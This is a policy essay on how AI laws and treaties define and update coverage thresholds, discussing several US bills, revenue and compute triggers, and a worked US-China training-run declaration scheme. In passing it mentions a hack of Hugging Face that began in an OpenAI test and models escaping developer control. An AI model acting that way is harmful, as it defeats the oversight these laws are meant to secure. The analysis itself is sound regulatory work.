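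The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act covers a system only if it cost over $100 million to train, valued at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Using cloud prices is sensible because the regulator can look them up without relying on the company's accounts. The revenue test is a problem because a new system has no revenue from the previous year unless the regulator treats it as a version of an older one.

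The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, but the bill's wording may not cover that hack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill defines reportable incidents as ones that happen outside structured testing, and covers only systems offered to third parties. The hack began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. Drafters could catch such gaps by applying each definition to the incident that prompted it.

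### Regulating the company instead of the model

A trigger based on a company's total revenue or spending makes some kinds of evasion harder. Splitting work among several models, or keeping the best one unreleased, doesn't change those totals, which auditors already check. The FRONTIER Act adds up the figures of affiliated companies, so moving research into a subsidiary doesn't lower the total.

But a company trigger can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, so it matters where drafters place the revenue test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. That draft required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer. The state laws use revenue only to pick out large developers for extra duties, so a developer with no revenue still has the basic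 duties.

Valuation is a worse trigger than revenue or spending, because it can change overnight without any change in a company's models. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define "AI company". A retailer that trains its own recommendation software could not tell whether it needed a charter. In a treaty, all these financial tests would be weak, since a government laboratory may have no revenue and no market value.

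Drafters also have to check that a law's duties are as broad as its trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, one training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations can bring a whole company under the law, but the company's risk framework has to cover only its "frontier models", which are those above 10<sup>26</sup>. The framework could leave out a more capable model that the company trained more efficiently, below the threshold.

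### Letting developers contest the result

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU AI Act, treats every model above a threshold as risky until its developer shows otherwise, so regulators can reasonably set the threshold low. It also helps verification by requiring the developer to produce the evidence, since the developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does.

The drawback is that nobody knows a contested model's status until someone decides. Weil and colleagues say a drafter has to settle what evidence is enough for an exemption, whether the developer, an outside body or the regulator decides, how long the exemption lasts, and whether it is automatic. Their example is a model that has been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk. Such an exemption should probably lapse if the developer trains the model further, since the evidence concerned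 the old version. Exemptions need more caution between rival states, because each government would be tempted to vouch for its own companies.

### A general clause behind a precise list

A precise list gives companies certainty but leaves out whatever the drafters didn't think of. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by backing its lists of chemicals with a general ban. Anthropic's draft bill lets the government block a model only on listed grounds. As Baker Botts describe it, the government must show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government could not block a model because it could help someone make nerve gas.

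The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as conduct without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Act also has a broad standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could apply to models nobody has yet imagined, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a given model meets it.

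Even a long list can have gaps. The bill counts only harm from a "single incident", a phrase the June draft left out. Ten cyberattacks that each killed 20 people would kill 200 in total, but none would reach the threshold.

A specification that relies on a general clause alone is too vague to verify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of their bill that defines the term as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The definition doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what score, so neither a developer nor an inspector could tell when training had to stop.

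Companies can also easily satisfy a broad duty to write reports without serving its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. A list of required measurements, backed by the general duty, would at least make a missing result obvious.

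### Who may change the number

Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that SB 1047's final draft provided only for inflation adjustments. The obstacles they identify are that companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law beyond what they intended, and the agency may lack expertise. They suggest reviews on a fixed timetable, a named body with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause that limits the scope of updates. The clause might, for example, restrict the law to the most advanced models in at least one field and to models that substantially increase a named harm.

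The updater can also use the purpose clause to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. In the FRONTIER Act, the update rule conflicts with the purpose. The Act requires the responsible official to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. If a dangerous model takes less compute to build each year, the threshold should fall, but the official may only raise it. The raise-only rule protects companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, but it also means the law will miss more dangerous models as algorithms improve.

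The bill is more flexible about methods. A verification organisation must explain how its tests will keep pace with new technology, and it can lose its licence if the tests become obsolete. Separating the parts that age at different speeds is a good idea, because changing a test needs much less political approval than changing who has to take it.

Legislators can also have good reasons to withhold the power to revise a specification. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds rulemaking powers very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. Bullock considers their near absence a weakness of the draft, but adds that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse such powers. Requiring each update to stay within a narrow range and come with published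 reasons would limit the abuse without freezing the number.

### One rule, updated three ways

The US-China bargain described earlier, in which each state declares large training runs in advance, can serve as a test. Suppose the threshold starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its purpose is to give notice of every new model at least as capable as one trained with that much compute when the agreement began. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, though the true rate may be quite different.

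| Years after signing | Compute needed for the original ability | Chips needed to do it in 72 days | Largest undeclared run under a fixed 10<sup>26</sup>, in first-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 40,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13,000 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,400 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,500 | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
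| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 490 | 8.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The chip numbers assume H100s at 40% utilisation.

A fixed number is the clearest option, and everyone can plan around it. But after three years, a state could secretly train a model equivalent to one at 27 times the original threshold without breaking the rule.

A threshold that falls on a schedule written into the agreement is almost as clear as a fixed one, but the drafters have to guess the rate. If they schedule a threefold fall each year and the true gain is twofold, the threshold is 3.4 times too low after three years, and states declare many runs that don't matter. If the true gain is fivefold, the threshold is 4.6 times too high. Both errors are smaller than those of a fixed threshold, which would be 8 times too high in the first case and 125 times too high in the second.

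A technical body could replace the guess with a measurement, but such bodies are slow. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years and at least 180 days' notice before a change takes effect. A number could therefore be two and a half years old by the time its replacement applied, and at the assumed rate it would be nearly 16 times too high. A yearly review with a month's notice would limit the error to a factor of about 3.3. If its members are rival states, the body may also deadlock, which would leave the old number in place and favour whichever state wants the looser rule.

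Combining the schedule with the technical body avoids most of these problems. The rewritten rule might run as follows.

1. Each state declares in advance any training run that will take a model's cumulative total above the threshold in force on the planned finishing date.
2. The threshold starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and falls by 24% every quarter, which makes a threefold fall each year.
3. Once a year, a joint technical body estimates the true rate by a published method. It may change the yearly factor to any value between 2 and 5.
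4. If the body can't agree, the current factor continues to apply.
5. A state need not declare further training of an existing model that uses less than a tenth of the threshold in a year.
6. When the threshold reaches a level at which verifiers can no longer find undeclared clusters with reasonable confidence, the states must meet to choose an additional target.

With quarterly steps, the number is never more than about a third too high if the rate is right. Under the fourth clause, a deadlock now favors the stricter rule, because a state that wants a looser one has to persuade the other state. The fifth clause means that a trivial adjustment to an old model doesn't need a declaration just because the model's original training is now above the threshold.

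A less obvious problem with the third clause is that a body that sees only declared runs can't tell when smaller, undeclared ones are reaching the same ability. It needs data from below the threshold, perhaps from openly available models or from a lower tier in which developers report only a model's total FLOP and its scores on a few standard tests. Even with good data, lowering the threshold corrects only for more efficient training, not for gains from extra compute when a model is used.

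By the fourth year, inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 490 chips. The sixth clause makes the states face this problem before the rule becomes unenforceable, though it doesn't solve it.

A ceiling would have a further difficulty that a duty to declare would not. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that as chips and algorithms improve, breaking a fixed ceiling brings a bigger jump in capability, so the temptation to break it grows. The post instead proposes limits that rise slowly. It would cap and tax total research compute and use a cap on individual training runs only as a backstop, because final runs use only about 10% of research and development compute. Rising limits reduce the temptation somewhat, but they suit a government that wants to slow progress rather than hold it at a fixed level.

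### What the proposals of late 2026 specify

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before the US Congress or being drafted. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they leave for the regulator to decide, and two diplomatic efforts leave even more undecided.

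| Proposal | What a monitor could observe | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training operations, revenue, AI spending, publication of a risk framework | Minimum contents of the framework; which changes to a model need a new assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | The evaluations a model must pass |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Results of tests by government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards; limits on capability growth or on inputs |
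| Manchester Compact | Nothing specific yet | All definitions and measurements |
| US-China statements | Nothing specific on human control | What counts as control, and how to check it |

The FRONTIER Act gives the most exact definition of whom it covers but demands the least in results. Rep. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the new version. An auditor could verify that a company had published its framework and followed it, but a company that promised less would find it easier to comply.

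Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. Release is easy to observe, so a breach would usually be obvious. But if the rule applies only to release, it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use, and it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on either how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. CAISI would choose between the two, and the choice matters because limits on capability growth need a reliable index of ability, while limits on inputs need an audit of computing. If companies specify their own bounds, as the wording seems to allow, each breach would be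 clear, but the bounds could differ widely between companies.

Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the proposal's sponsors, describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the threefold rate assumed above, any compute threshold Congress wrote into the bill today would be about five times too high by then. That is a fair reason to leave the number to CAISI, but Congress could still specify what CAISI must measure and when it must publish a first limit.

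Anthropic's chief executive has offered lawmakers an outline that includes risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and mandatory safety thresholds, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The only element with a number is a 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models.

The diplomatic texts are much vaguer. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could make incident disclosure checkable fairly quickly by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how many days a company has to report it. Turning "Humans must remain in control" into a test would take much longer.

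Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the US-China talks in November but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". The two governments took a more concrete step in September, when Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. Each government can at least see whether the other uses it.

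### Principles first, or measurements first?

Negotiators have reasons to settle principles before details. Governments that disagree about which dangers matter will fight over every threshold, and a threshold set early may lock in a compromise that nobody would choose a year later. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken roughly this view and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

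The objection to a principle without a measurement is that nobody can verify it, so it can't reassure a suspicious rival. This objection applies to the Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions. After a disputed incident, each government may conclude that the other is cheating, and the agreement could leave them trusting each other less than before.

Parties can also agree on a measurement while disagreeing about the principle. felipecalerof thinks it would be very hard to write rules for risks such as loss of control, because people disagree about what the danger is and what protection would be enough. A general limit on research compute avoids that argument. One government could accept it because it fears rogue AI, and another because it fears unemployment. The 1963 test ban worked somewhat like this, since the two sides never resolved their dispute over inspections and banned what they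 could already detect.

Governments may also lack the time to work out details after they have agreed on principles. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a shocking AI incident to sharply increase political willingness to act. He thinks that public debate would then centre on a simple slogan, probably "ban superintelligence", and that legislators new to the subject would write the rules. He wants people to draft excellent legislation now, while they can still think carefully.

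Drafting the measurements first seems better, because it doesn't commit anyone to a limit. Technical teams could prepare definitions, counting rules and revision procedures for several targets, test them on real company records, and leave the thresholds for politicians to set. Meanwhile, agreements on principle could name the body responsible for the missing details and set a deadline for them. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be a modest start in the United States. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. Legislators would then have data on this activity before deciding whether to limit it.
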